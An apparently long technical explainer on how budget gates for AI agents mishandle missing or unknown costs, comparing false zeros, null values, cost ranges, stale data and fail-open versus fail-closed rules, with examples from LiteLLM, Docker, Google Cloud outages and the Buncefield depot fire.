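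According to IT World Canada, the changes Google promised afterwards included preventing its quota automation from making fast changes worldwide, better monitoring for wrong configurations, and a database that handles failed writes better. Slowing the automation would limit the damage from any wrong reading, not just a zero.

FutureSearch and Google both wrongly recorded usage as zero, with opposite effects. FutureSearch compared recorded usage with what a customer could afford, so the error let the customer use more. Google's automation used recorded usage to judge how much a service needed, so the service got too little.

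A company can make both errors with the same spending record. Suppose it sets each team's monthly cap for AI agents at 120% of what the team spent the month before. One team spends $8,000 a month, but half of that goes to an unpriced model, so the record shows $4,000 and the new cap is $4,800. Nobody notices at first, because the gate also counts only half the spending and would let the team spend $9,600. Once someone adds the missing price, the gate counts all the spending and stops the team after 18 days of a 30-day month. The team would probably blame the new price for the shutdown, although the error was in the old record used to set the cap.

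### Why free models need an explicit zero

Some companies run models on their own machines and don't charge staff for using them. It makes sense to keep those models available after a team has spent its budget, because another call adds nothing to the bill. The simplest way to write this exemption is to skip the budget check when a model's price is zero. But if the program also records a missing price as zero, the exemption also covers paid models whose prices nobody has entered. A team that had used up its $500 budget could then spend another $40 a day on such a model until someone entered the price.

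LiteLLM's customers have wanted such an exemption. A code change proposed in April 2026, pull request 25645, would "allow zero-cost models to stay unblocked" when a budget is exceeded, according to its title on CodSpeed, a software speed-testing service. LiteLLM's current documentation describes a rule with that effect. If a customer sets both the input and output prices of a model to 0, LiteLLM skips every budget check for it, including those for the user, the team and the whole organisation. If the prices are null or undefined, LiteLLM treats the model as having a cost and still applies the checks.

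This rule avoids the simple mistake of treating an empty price as free, but it gives only partial protection, because a call to a model without a price still adds $0 to the spending record. A team that has used up its budget on priced models can't use the unpriced one, but a team with money left can use it without limit. Those calls never raise the team's recorded spending, so the budget check on each one passes.

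A developer who doesn't know the price of a new model may enter 0 as a placeholder. LiteLLM would treat that as an explicit zero and exempt the model from all budget checks, which is worse than leaving the price blank. The documentation doesn't explain how the exemption handles models billed by the second or by the page, whose token prices might correctly be 0.

### What happens when a router picks the cheapest model

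A router is a program that decides which model, or which copy of a model, handles each request. Some routers choose the cheapest option available. If such a router counts a missing price as zero, it will always choose a model with no recorded price, however much that model actually costs.

Routing requests to a model because its unknown price is recorded as zero also makes the budget gate less accurate. Suppose a company's agents use one model that costs $4 per million input tokens and another that costs $10 but has no price in the table. At first the unpriced model accounts for a tenth of the spending, so a $10 cap stops an agent at about $11. The company then turns on cheapest-first routing to save money, and the router sends every request to the unpriced model. Most of the work now costs $10 per million input tokens instead of $4, but recorded spending no longer increases, so the gate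 never stops the agent. The dashboard shows that spending has fallen to zero, so the change appears to have saved money.

LiteLLM's router avoids this by assuming a high price. In its lowest-cost mode, it removes model copies that aren't working or have reached their usage limits, then looks up the price of each remaining model. It assigns a cost of $1 to any model missing from the price table, according to LiteLLM's *Router* documentation. Nearby examples in the documentation state prices per token. If the $1 is also per token, the router ranks an unlisted model at 250,000 times the input price of Opus 5.5 and will choose it only when every listed model is unavailable.

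This default has a drawback too, because the router will pass over an unlisted model even when it is the cheapest. But the company overpays by no more than the difference between the two models' prices, and the gate can still count the spending. With a default of zero, the router may choose the most expensive model, and the gate would count none of the charge.

The $1 default affects only the choice of model. If the router uses an unlisted model, LiteLLM still records the finished call at $0. The high default also doesn't help when the price table wrongly lists a price as zero. The router would rank a model with a placeholder price of 0 first, and the model would also be exempt from the budget if the placeholder covered both token prices.

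The exemption and the routing rule can reinforce each other. Many agents switch to another model when the gate refuses the one they asked for. If the gate still allows only models with a recorded price of zero, an agent that has used up its budget will switch to one of them automatically. If that model actually charges, the gate's refusal has moved the agent to a model whose cost it can't count, and the agent can keep spending until someone compares the record with the provider's bill.

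## How can spending records keep unknown costs separate from zero?

A spending record can keep unknown costs separate from zero by storing a status next to each amount. A $0 charge marked "priced" is a known zero, while a charge marked "unpriced" is one that nobody has worked out yet. The status protects a budget only if the check that enforces the cap uses it. Some products record the status but leave unknown charges out of the total they compare with the cap.

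### A status for each charge

Oceans LLM is a gateway that, like LiteLLM, passes requests to model providers and tracks what they cost. Oceans LLM's *Budgets and Spending* lists four states for a charge:

| Status | Meaning | Counts toward the budget |
|---|---|---|
| `priced` | The gateway has a usage count and an exact price | Yes |
| `legacy_estimated` | An estimate, apparently from an older pricing method | Yes |
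| `unpriced` | The gateway has a usage count but no exact price | No |
| `usage_missing` | The gateway has no usage count it can read | No |

A call can become `unpriced` because the price list doesn't cover its model or the service tier the customer chose. The gateway is designed not to guess the cost from a similar model's price. Oceans LLM's *Pricing Catalog and Accounting* describes this as "fail-closed accounting".

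That makes sense for an invoice, since no team pays an amount that nobody can justify. But the budget gate then treats unknown charges as zero. Suppose a team has a weekly budget of $100 and has made $60 worth of priced calls and 3,000 unpriced ones. The administrators' report lists all 3,000, so a person reading it can see that the total is incomplete. The gate compares only the $60 with the $100 and keeps allowing calls.

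Even a `priced` charge can be too low, because Oceans doesn't yet charge for reading from or writing to a provider's cache, and cached text can be a large part of an agent's bill.

The gateway can also lose a charge after computing it. Suppose a team has spent $9.98 of a $10 hard limit and makes calls that cost six cents each. Before a call, the gateway checks only whether recorded spending has reached $10, so the call goes through. It then calculates a new total of $10.04 and doesn't record the charge because that total is over the limit, so the record stays at $9.98. As Oceans describes the rule, the next call would go through as well, and the provider would bill for both. Recording the charge with a status such as "over budget" would stop the agent at the next check.

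agentgateway's *Model costs* divides the statuses differently, using "Unpriced" for a model that is in the price list without rates and "Missing" for one that isn't in the list. The distinction helps whoever has to fix the list, but agentgateway's summary adds up only the recorded costs, so the total may be low because some requests weren't priced.

LiteLLM still stores a zero when it can't price a call, but it now flags some of those zeros. According to LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking*, the program logs a warning and increases a counter when a call uses tokens but is recorded as $0 on a model with a nonzero rate. The counter includes a reason, such as a missing price or a calculation error. Calls without a usage report aren't flagged, and calls to a model with no price entry at all don't seem to be either. The flag is stored separately from the amount, so the spending total doesn't change.

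Anthropic's gateway for company users of Claude estimates a call's cost when it lacks the information to calculate it. *Claude apps gateway spend limits* sets a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for any model the gateway can't identify. If a streamed answer breaks off before the usage report, the gateway charges for the text already sent, at about four characters per token. Both estimates count toward the cap, so neither call is counted as free. Either estimate can be too low, though. A new model priced like Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens, would cost 60% more for input than the estimate, and a charge based on the text sent leaves out hidden reasoning. A record should therefore mark such amounts as estimates, so that people know to replace them when the real figure arrives.

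### Why null is only half the answer

A program can leave an unknown cost as null instead of estimating it. MockServer, a tool for testing software against simulated services, has a price lookup function that returns null for an unknown model. MockServer's *Class LlmPricing* explains that this lets the calling program distinguish a free model from one whose price is unknown.

The main standard for billing data, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS), requires the same. It gives cloud, software and AI companies a common format for their bills. Under version 1.4 of FOCUS's *Null Handling*, a provider must use null for an absent value in any column that allows nulls, and must not enter a placeholder number such as 0. The announced changes for version 1.5, which FOCUS scheduled for ratification on 3 December 2026, don't affect this rule. If a column doesn't allow nulls, a provider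 without a figure can enter neither null nor a placeholder, so it presumably has to hold the row back, and the charge appears late.

Recording an unknown cost as null avoids a false zero in the row, but a database sum skips nulls, so the total still treats the cost as zero. The program that computes the total has to keep track of the uncertainty, most simply by counting the unknown charges. A total of "$2.00 plus one unknown charge" is accurate, but a budget gate can't compare it with a cap.

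### Totals with a minimum and a maximum

A gate can make the comparison if each charge has a lowest and a highest possible amount. For a known charge the two are equal. The program adds the minimums and the maximums separately, so the total is also a range:

| Charge | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls with a usage report and a price | $6.20 | $6.20 |
| Web search that failed, which the provider doesn't bill | $0.00 | $0.00 |
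| Model call that timed out | $0.00 | $1.50 |
| Total | $6.20 | $7.70 |

The request determines the maximum cost of the call that timed out. If the agent sent 200,000 tokens to Opus 5.5 without caching and limited the reply to 35,000, the input costs at most $0.80 and the reply at most $0.70. The minimum is zero because the provider may never have received the request.

Some products already report one end of such a range. LiteLLM can run guardrails, which are checks on what goes into or comes out of a model, and some of them charge by the unit. Its daily report counts the units with no known price, and LiteLLM describes the reported guardrail spending as "a lower bound" when that count is above zero. However, if the database query for guardrail costs fails, the report still arrives with that part empty.

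Comparing a range with a cap can give three results instead of two. The action fits if the highest possible total, including the action, is within the cap. It doesn't fit if even the lowest possible total is over the cap. Otherwise the result is unknown. With the range above and a cap of $10:

| Cost of the next call | Total afterwards | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| At most $2.00 | $6.20 to $9.70 | True |
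| At most $2.50 | $6.20 to $10.20 | Unknown |
| Exactly $4.00 | $10.20 to $11.70 | False |

A gate that guarantees spending stays within its cap can admit the $2.00 call but not the $2.50 one. It could admit the $2.50 call later, under the same cap, if the provider reports that the timed-out call cost $0.90. The total would then be exactly $7.10, and a call costing at most $2.50 would bring it to no more than $9.60.

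If any charge has no maximum, the total has none either, so the gate can never confirm that an action fits under the cap. It can still rule an action out when the known charges alone exceed the cap. For example, known charges of $10.40 exceed a $10 cap whatever the unknown charge turns out to be. SQL's null loses this information, because adding $10.40 to null gives null, and comparing null with the cap gives "unknown".

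Three-valued logic, which works with true, false and unknown, also covers an agent with several caps. An action is within all of them only if every comparison is true, so a single false rules it out. Suppose an agent has a token cap and a dollar cap, and it tries to call a model whose price is unknown, which makes the dollar comparison unknown too. If the call would exceed the token cap, the gate can refuse it without knowing the price. If the call fits within the token cap, the combined result is still unknown, and the company needs a rule for what to do next.

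Ranges can become too wide to be useful. An agent's 100 unsettled calls, each costing up to $0.10, widen the range by $10, even if such calls usually cost $0.02. Faster settlement narrows the range without weakening the guarantee.

### How old the data can be

A status or a range can describe only charges that are in the record, so when billing data arrives late, there is no row to mark. In *Missing AI agent cost data is not zero*, Hughes, a developer who also built a free budget limiter for agents, describes a daily report that showed $0 after the agents had run all morning. The report ran at 07:00, and the provider often hadn't yet billed for work that finished at 05:30. Hughes now marks each source as known, partial or unknown for each day. A day without data appears as "unmeasured", and the total is marked "incomplete" until data from every source has arrived.

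A budget gate needs a stricter version of this, because it has to decide while the data is incomplete. If something limits how fast the agents can spend, the gate can work out how much may be missing:

highest possible spending = recorded spending + highest spending rate × age of the data

Suppose the record is complete up to 09:00 and shows $410, the cap is $500, and the agents can spend at most $30 an hour. By noon, total spending could have reached $500, so the gate can no longer verify that any paid action fits under the cap. The freshness limit is therefore three hours. If the record showed $200, the limit would be ten hours. A fixed rule, such as rejecting data more than six hours old, is easier to program but too lenient near the cap and too strict far from it.

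The age of spending data has to be measured from the time through which the data is complete. A file downloaded at noon may only cover spending up to the previous midnight, so measuring from the download time would make the data look twelve hours newer than it is. FOCUS added fields for recency and completeness in version 1.3, according to the Linux Foundation's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3 to Deepen Cloud and SaaS Billing Transparency* (2025).

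The time of a program's last run can be misleading too. LiteLLM has a background job that calculates the cost of batches, which are large sets of requests that a provider processes later. LiteLLM's *Prometheus metrics* lists a timestamp for the job's last run and separate counts of batches priced and errors. An alert on the timestamp detects a job that has stopped, but operators also need the two counts to detect one that runs on time and fails on every batch.

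### Alerts when data stops

CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, makes customers choose what an alarm does without data. Suppose a company has an alarm for high hourly spending, and the spending figures stop arriving. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* gives four settings:

| Setting | Alarm state when all recent data is missing | Effect on a high-spending alarm |
|---|---|---|
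| `notBreaching` | OK | Treats missing spending as acceptable, like a false zero |
| `breaching` | ALARM | Reports high spending, though the data feed may be at fault |
| `ignore` | Same as before | Usually stays at OK |
| `missing` (the default) | INSUFFICIENT_DATA | Shows that nobody knows |

No single setting for missing data suits every measurement. AWS recommends `notBreaching` for a count that produces data only when an error occurs, because missing data then means there were no errors. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends `breaching` for a heartbeat, a regular signal that a system sends to show it is working. For alarms that automatically shut down a rented machine, AWS advises `missing`, since the data can stop while the machine is healthy.

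For spending, the default is the most informative choice, but a company has to set up a notification for INSUFFICIENT_DATA or the state may change without anyone noticing. Even the strict setting can be slow to react. In one of AWS's examples, an alarm stays at OK under all four settings when the oldest of its last five readings is fine and the other four are missing, which at five-minute intervals means 20 minutes without data. If a company watches many agents through one query and a single agent's figures disappear from the results, CloudWatch changes that agent's state to OK whatever setting the company chose.

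An idle agent sends no charges either, so a lack of charges doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong. The billing program can distinguish the two cases by sending an explicit zero whenever it has checked and found no charges. It can also compare costs with activity, as FutureSearch's new check on finished tasks does.

An alert should run on a different system from the one it watches. LiteLLM's *Alerting / Webhooks* advises customers to monitor for missing data from outside the gateway, because a gateway that has stopped can't reliably send an alert. LiteLLM also measures how much of a provider's bill it has captured, and this value is NaN when the comparison with the bill produces no result. An alert that fires when the captured share is below 90% won't fire on NaN, because NaN doesn't count as less than 90%, so the company needs a second alert for NaN.

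### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

A reading that stops changing can do more harm than one that disappears, because it still looks plausible. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the safety and environmental regulators' official investigation, describes how two safeguards failed that night.

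The tank held 6 million litres and had been filling since the previous evening. At 03:05 the level on the control room screen stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing in. The gauge had alarms at three different levels, but they all used the same reading, which stayed below the lowest alarm level. Staff relied on the alarms to tell them when to act. A separate switch, set higher, should have closed the valves. It didn't work because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers hadn't fitted one because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering.

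The tank overflowed at 05:37. Before a late increase, the pipeline delivered 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres would have flowed in after the gauge stuck. The explosion came just after 06:01. It injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always log the fault. Later versions of the gauge system could sound an alarm if the level didn't match the data on how the tank was filling, and that alarm might have alerted staff in time.

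A spending total sticks in the same way when new charges fail to import and the gate keeps using the last figure. A gate can detect this by comparing the total with the number of paid calls. If agents have made 500 calls in the past hour and the total hasn't moved, the record is probably wrong. More warning levels don't help if they all use the same stuck total, just as three alarms didn't help at Buncefield. Anthropic's gateway, for example, warns developers at 75% and 95% of their cap, but Anthropic notes that the spending they see is the same estimate the gateway uses to enforce the cap. If that estimate is too low, both warnings and the cap come too late.

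A spending limit enforced by the provider is more independent of the company's own records because it uses the provider's count. The limit may not stop spending, which is a reason to test it before relying on it. A company could set a cap of a few dollars on a spare account and check that spending stops there.

### Comparing the record with the bill

The provider's bill is an independent measurement of spending that most companies already have. If the bill and the spending record show the same token counts but different dollar amounts, LiteLLM suggests calculating the cost by hand from the provider's usage figures and published prices. If the result matches the bill, the fault is probably in LiteLLM's formula or price list.

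A record with ranges allows a sharper test than LiteLLM's 10% rule of thumb. Suppose a month's charges add up to between $46,000 and $48,500, and the bill is $50,000. The bill is only about 3% above the top of the range, well below LiteLLM's threshold. But apart from small differences in rounding and dates, a bill above the range means that some charges are missing or at least one maximum is wrong. A bill of $47,200 would pass the range test, but some charges could still be wrong, since errors can cancel out.

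A bill that gives only a total can show that spending is missing from the record but not which agent was responsible. For providers whose billing supports them, FOCUS 1.5 adds columns that identify the user or service account behind a charge and the key used. Companies could then find calls that bypassed their gateway by looking for charges under keys that the gateway doesn't use. Finding a script that used the gateway's own key would require comparing individual requests.

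## Should a gate refuse an action when it cannot tell the cost?

If the spending record marks unknown costs, a gate can detect when there isn't enough information to tell whether an action fits under the cap. The company still has to decide whether the gate should then refuse the action or allow it. Refusing is the better rule when nothing else limits the loss. When there is an independent limit, such as a prepaid balance or a cap on tokens, allowing the action often costs the company less than stopping the work. The choice also depends on what a refusal would interrupt.

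### The case for refusing

An old rule in computer security is that a system should deny access unless a stated condition permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their reasoning, reprinted in Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, is that a bug in a rule that grants permission tends to turn away people who should get in, and somebody soon finds out. A bug in a rule that blocks access tends to let people through instead, "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use".

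The simple gate shown earlier in pseudocode specifies when to block a call, which is why a NaN passes. To follow Saltzer and Schroeder, a programmer would instead specify when to allow one, which is only if the gate has a price, a usage estimate and a complete spending total, and the new total is at or below the cap. The gate would then refuse in every other case, including those the programmer didn't anticipate, but a false zero would still pass.

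MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, covers failing open, where a product is designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available ones. For example, a network switch normally sends data only to the machine it is meant for, but when its table of addresses overflows, it may start sending everything to every machine. An attacker can overfill the table on purpose. According to MITRE, designers usually let products fail open so that they "fail functional" and keep support costs down, but at a minimum, this creates a false sense of security. If a budget gate allows actions when it can't tell their cost, a manager who sees a $5 cap may wrongly believe the company can't lose more than $5.

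Agents make failing open more dangerous because they can repeat an action thousands of times before anyone looks. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions. Each call cost roughly $3.33, and the charges grew by at least $830 a minute on average. At that rate, if a person had received an alert at the start and taken ten minutes to respond, the company would still have lost more than $8,000.

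Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent was reconciling a ledger for a financial company when it encountered a corrupted null value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. This was a retry loop, although Churchill calls it failing open. Neither account says whether the company had a budget gate or what the gate recorded, so the case is evidence of how fast an agent can spend, but not of what happens when a price is missing. It does suggest that a simple limit on the number of calls would help. A limit of 200 would have stopped the agent at about $670, even if nobody knew the price of a call.

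Salim, in *Why Unknown Model Pricing Should Fail Closed in AI-Agent Runtimes*, argues that a pricing mistake in an ordinary program affects one request, while an agent may repeat it 10, 20 or 50 times. Salim is building a tool that blocks unpriced calls, and so has an interest in the answer. Some of the causes of missing prices that Salim lists are fairly harmless. For example, the provider will usually reject a misspelled model name without charging. A fallback model that costs more than the one it replaces is more worrying, because the call succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

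A refusal stops the work immediately, so somebody is likely to investigate. If the gate wrongly allows an action, the mistake may not show up until the bill arrives. AWS logs an agent's call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later, according to InfoQ (2026). FutureSearch, the research company that accidentally stopped charging its customers, didn't notice for six and a half days. If its billing program had refused new jobs as soon as it found no cost data, customers would probably have complained the same morning. The company had been charging them about $50 an hour, so a six-hour outage would have cost it about $300 in revenue, plus some goodwill, compared with about $9,600 for the fault it didn't notice.

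Unmeasured spending also makes abuse more likely. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that criminals with stolen access to AI models have run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

### When a refusal does the damage

Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder's rule assumes that refusing a request leaves the system in a safe state, which is no longer always true. They were writing about access to information, where a user whose request fails still has the information they had before. Refusal can be unsafe when software controls physical things. In Lappeenranta, Finland, an attack flooded the internet connection of a building's heating system, and the heaters kept rebooting to restore the connection until the heating shut down. Massacci also notes that a US government catalogue of security measures directs organisations to choose between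 failing open and failing closed but gives no guidance on how to choose.

Stopping an agent isn't always safe either. An agent might rent a $2-an-hour machine and use a six-cent model call to check whether the job on it has finished. If the gate refuses that call on a Friday evening, the machine may run all weekend and cost $120. A gate should let through actions that only stop spending, such as shutting down a machine or cancelling an order. When the gate halts an agent, something else has to shut down whatever the agent left running.

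How much work a refusal blocks depends on which figure is missing. If the gate lacks a price for one model, it can refuse calls to that model and allow the rest. If it lacks a past charge, the total spent so far is uncertain, and a strict gate may refuse everything. A user who presses "stop" during a long answer could block an agent permanently, because the usage report for that answer may never arrive. A company whose gate refuses actions when a past charge is unknown needs a way to resolve that charge, for example by recording the highest amount the call could have cost.

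Price data can also fail for reasons unrelated to spending. One extra curly bracket caused LiteLLM's price-file incident in January 2026. During that incident, a strict gate would have refused every call to GPT-5.2 on installations with an old backup list, even for companies that were nowhere near their caps.

Docker's budgets allow unpriced calls but leave them out of the dollar total because "there is no honest number to add". Docker's examples of unpriced models include local and private ones. Many of these charge nothing per call, so refusing them would block free calls only because their price isn't listed. Docker labels the total on the developer's screen "unpriced spend" so that it doesn't just look low. A developer who knows the price can enter it in the agent's settings, and later calls will count toward the total.

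Docker's caps on tokens and working time still apply to unpriced models. A token cap can limit the loss in dollars if the developer can name a price the model won't exceed. One of Docker's sample budgets allows 100,000 tokens, which would cost at most $2.00 at Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million, plus whatever the last turn added. A time cap is much looser. Docker's example for an unattended job allows 15 minutes, and the accounting agent would have spent about $12,500 in that time.

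These caps are optional. If a developer sets only a dollar cap and the agent uses only unpriced models, the run has no limit, just a warning. A warning may be enough for a developer watching the screen, but nobody is likely to see it during an overnight job.

### How a quota check stopped Google Cloud

Requests to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, a program that checks whether the sender has permission and enough quota. On 12 June 2025 it crashed worldwide. The outage disrupted Ventrata's online checkout, and the company's status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), reproduces Google's full report.

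Google had added code for extra quota checks on 29 May, but it didn't run until a policy change triggered it on 12 June. The new policy contained blank fields by mistake, and Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. The code couldn't handle a blank value, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same fields and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the new check everywhere within 40. One of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting copies of Service Control queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google promised to split the program into separate parts that fail open, so requests still go through when one check breaks.

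Google's report describes a crash rather than a deliberate refusal. When Service Control crashed, it couldn't approve any request, including those with valid permissions and plenty of quota. A gate designed to fail closed would have rejected only the requests that depended on the faulty policy, ideally with an error naming the blank field, and kept checking the others. A programmer can prevent this kind of crash in a budget gate by catching errors in the cost check and turning them into an explicit "unknown". The gate can then apply the company's rule for unknown costs.

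Service Control may also have refused some users' requests. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, reports in *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that tests of Spotify returned "unauthorized" errors throughout the outage. Working from outside Google, it inferred that some copies of Service Control had treated the blank fields as a lack of permission. Google's own report mentions only the crashes. If ThousandEyes is right, refusing requests because of blank data shut those users out as completely as a crash would have.

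In its first analysis, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google says it recovered by bypassing a quota check. It also took a quota check out of use to restore service in the December 2020 outage. Google can afford this for a short time because the extra usage runs on its own machines, and it may still be able to bill for that usage later. A company whose agents buy tokens from a provider has to pay for the extra usage. Failing open would also be a poor rule for permission checks, since strangers could then read customers' data. Google doesn't say in its report whether its promise covers permission checks.

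Agents could cause the same kind of database overload. If a price lookup fails and 200 agents all retry immediately, their requests may keep the lookup from recovering. Google plans to make its programs wait a random and increasing time between retries. A budget gate can also reduce retries by telling the agent why it refused, since trying again won't produce a missing price.

### Rate limiters and the cost of strict checks

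A rate limiter restricts how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and some widely used ones allow requests when they can't check the limit. Envoy, a program that directs traffic between services, can check with a separate service whether each request is within its limit. If that service doesn't respond in time (20 milliseconds by default), Envoy lets the request through unless an administrator has turned on the `failure_mode_deny` setting. Envoy can also check whether a sender has permission, but by default it refuses the request if it can't reach the permission service.

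Stripe also chose to make the rate limiters on its payment service fail open. In a 2017 engineering post, it advised programmers to catch every error in the limiter, so that a bug or a database failure wouldn't affect customers' requests. If Stripe refuses a valid request, a shop may lose a sale, whereas letting through an extra request usually uses only a little computing time.

If one action could cost more than the company can afford to lose, a budget gate should be modeled on Envoy's permission check rather than on a rate limiter. A rate limiter also counts usage against a limit, but it mainly protects against overload, which ends when traffic falls, while money an agent has spent is usually gone.

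Another argument against strict checks is that they are slower. TokenOps, Microsoft's system for controlling what an agent's run costs, keeps the run's total in a shared store when the run's agents work in separate processes. A strict, fail-closed check has to read that store over the network before each call. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy instead and updates the shared store just after the call.

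Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that a system should check every access, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier result. A local copy of the total is a remembered result, and it can be out of date when several agents spend at once. If $0.50 of the budget remains and ten agents each start a $0.50 call before their copies update, the run finishes $4.50 over its cap.

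For most agents, the delay seems a weak reason to accept that risk, because a network read within one data centre typically takes about a millisecond, while a model call often takes several seconds. The more serious drawback is that a strict gate stops every agent whenever the shared store is down. Microsoft gives no figures for the delay or for how often TokenOps wrongly halts a run.

Microsoft treats halting as a last resort because stopping a legitimate run is itself an outage. TokenOps first tries to make the next call cheaper, for example by switching models or shortening the prompt. If it halts a run, it refuses every later call until an operator resumes the run, so the agent can't get around the refusal by trying another model.

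In 27 test runs, these rules cut the average cost from $0.068 to $0.014, and the share of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. That rise somewhat overstates the benefit of TokenOps, because the comparison runs had no cost control and any run that went over the cap counted as a failure, even if it completed its task. Still, the results suggest that a gate can intervene without losing most of the work. Switching to a cheaper model requires knowing both models' prices, so it doesn't help an agent whose only alternatives have no known price.

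### Comparing the expected losses

A company can compare the two rules by estimating what each would cost on average. Allowing the action is better if:

value of the action + harm from refusing > expected cost

Suppose an action is worth $2. It costs $0.20 with a probability of 95% and $200 with a probability of 5%, perhaps because the agent sometimes starts a large job. If a refusal does no other harm, the comparison is between $2 and:

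expected cost = 0.95 × $0.20 + 0.05 × $200 = $10.19

The gate should refuse, even though the action would be worth its price 19 times out of 20. Now suppose an independent limit stops the spending at $20:

expected cost = 0.95 × $0.20 + 0.05 × $20 = $1.19

Allowing is now better. The advantage is slightly smaller than it looks, because a job that stops at $20 probably produces nothing. The expected value is then $1.90, which leaves an average gain of $0.71. Other changes can reverse the answer again:

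| Situation | Expected benefit of allowing | Expected cost | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other limit | $2.00 | $10.19 | Refuse |
| Spending stops at $20 | $1.90 | $1.19 | Allow |
| The limit is $20, but late data lets spending reach $60 | $1.90 | $3.19 | Refuse |
| No other limit, but a refusal would waste $9 of finished work | $11.00 | $10.19 | Allow |

The decision also depends on the probability of the high cost. Without a limit, allowing the action is worthwhile only if that probability is below about 0.9%. With the $20 limit, it can be as high as 8.3%. A company that isn't sure whether the probability is 2% or 6% doesn't need a more precise estimate, because in either case it should refuse the action if there is no limit and allow it if there is.

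The $20 limit has to be independent of whatever made the cost unknown. A second dollar cap that uses the same price list isn't independent, because it would also count the unpriced call as zero. A prepaid balance works if it doesn't refill automatically. A provider's own limit works if the company allows for its reporting lag, and a token cap works if the company assumes a high enough price.

Limits on the number of actions also qualify, because they don't need a price. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports on a test by Forcepoint, a security company, in which a research agent encountered a source that kept suggesting more topics to look up. Without limits on its behaviour, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had a call budget, a limit on how deep its searches could go, and an automatic stop for runs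 that branched out too far. It made one call, which cost $0.02. Forcepoint chose the 500-call maximum and the two-cent price for the demonstration, so the size of the saving means little. The test also doesn't show which of the three limits prevented the extra calls.

Averages can understate the risk when an agent repeats an action. If the uncertainty is about a model's price, 50 calls to it will either all be cheap or all be expensive. In the example, the agent would have a 5% chance of spending $10,000. A small company might reasonably refuse that risk even if allowing the action would be better on average.

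The same pattern makes a trial call valuable, because once the charge for the first call arrives, the company knows what the other 49 will cost. With the $20 limit, it risks $20 to find out whether it can gain $1.80 on each of the remaining calls. But the agent has to wait for the charge before it continues, and with some billing data that could take a day.

The 5% in the example is invented. A company can estimate its own figure from past actions whose costs were unknown at first and became known later. Stripe's 2017 post suggests running a new limiter without enforcing it to see which requests it would have blocked. A company could measure the harm from refusing by doing this with a strict budget rule for a few weeks, then checking the bill to see how many of the calls it would have blocked were cheap.

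### Rules between refusing and allowing

Kubernetes is a system for running programs on a group of shared machines. If a team has a quota for processor time or memory, Kubernetes can reject a new program that doesn't declare how much of that resource it needs. An administrator can also set a default amount, which Kubernetes fills in before admitting the program. For some other resources, such as temporary disk space, Kubernetes admits programs with no declared amount even when the team has a quota.

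A default memory limit works well because the system can enforce it by killing a program that tries to exceed it. A budget gate cannot enforce a default price, because the provider charges its own price regardless of the default. The gate can enforce a default limit on the number of calls or the length of a reply, so these defaults are safer than a guessed price.

Kubernetes also has an autoscaler, which adds copies of a program when load rises and removes them when it falls. If some copies send no readings, the autoscaler counts them as idle when it might add copies and as busy when it might remove some. Missing data therefore makes it more cautious about both changes.

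For example, suppose a program has four copies and a target average load of 50%. Three copies report 80% and the fourth reports nothing. If the autoscaler ignored the fourth, the average would be 80%, and it would increase the number of copies to seven (4 × 80/50 = 6.4, rounded up). Instead, it counts the fourth as idle, which lowers the average to 60%, so it increases the number to five.

A gate that decides whether to allow a purchase should assume that a missing cost is high. A program that cuts unused budgets should also assume that missing usage is high, which would have prevented Google's mistake in December 2020. But a program that raises the budgets of busy teams should assume that missing usage is low. No single default amount works for all three, so the spending record should mark the cost as unknown, and each program should make its own assumption.

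Another option is to ask a person. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. A person can often find the missing cost, for instance by looking up a new model's price on the provider's website. But people are slow and expensive compared with most calls. If a decision takes two minutes and the person's time costs $60 an hour, the approval costs $2, as much as the example action is worth.

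It therefore makes more sense for the gate to ask for the model's price than for permission to make one call. Once someone has entered the price, the gate can handle thousands of calls to that model without help. Nobody could have approved the accounting agent's calls one at a time, because it made about 250 a minute, and a person who gets that many requests may start approving them without reading them. Individual approval suits rare, expensive actions such as renting a cluster of machines. If nobody answers, the gate should refuse. Otherwise, a request made when nobody is available, such as at 3 a.m., could get around the cap.

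A company can also set aside a small allowance for unknown costs. For example, it might take $1 out of a $10 budget and let agents use up to 50,000 tokens on unpriced models. At $20 per million, those tokens would cost at most $1. If the price turned out to be $100 per million, they could cost $5, which is more than planned but still limited. The allowance lets the agent keep working for a while and gives someone time to find the price.

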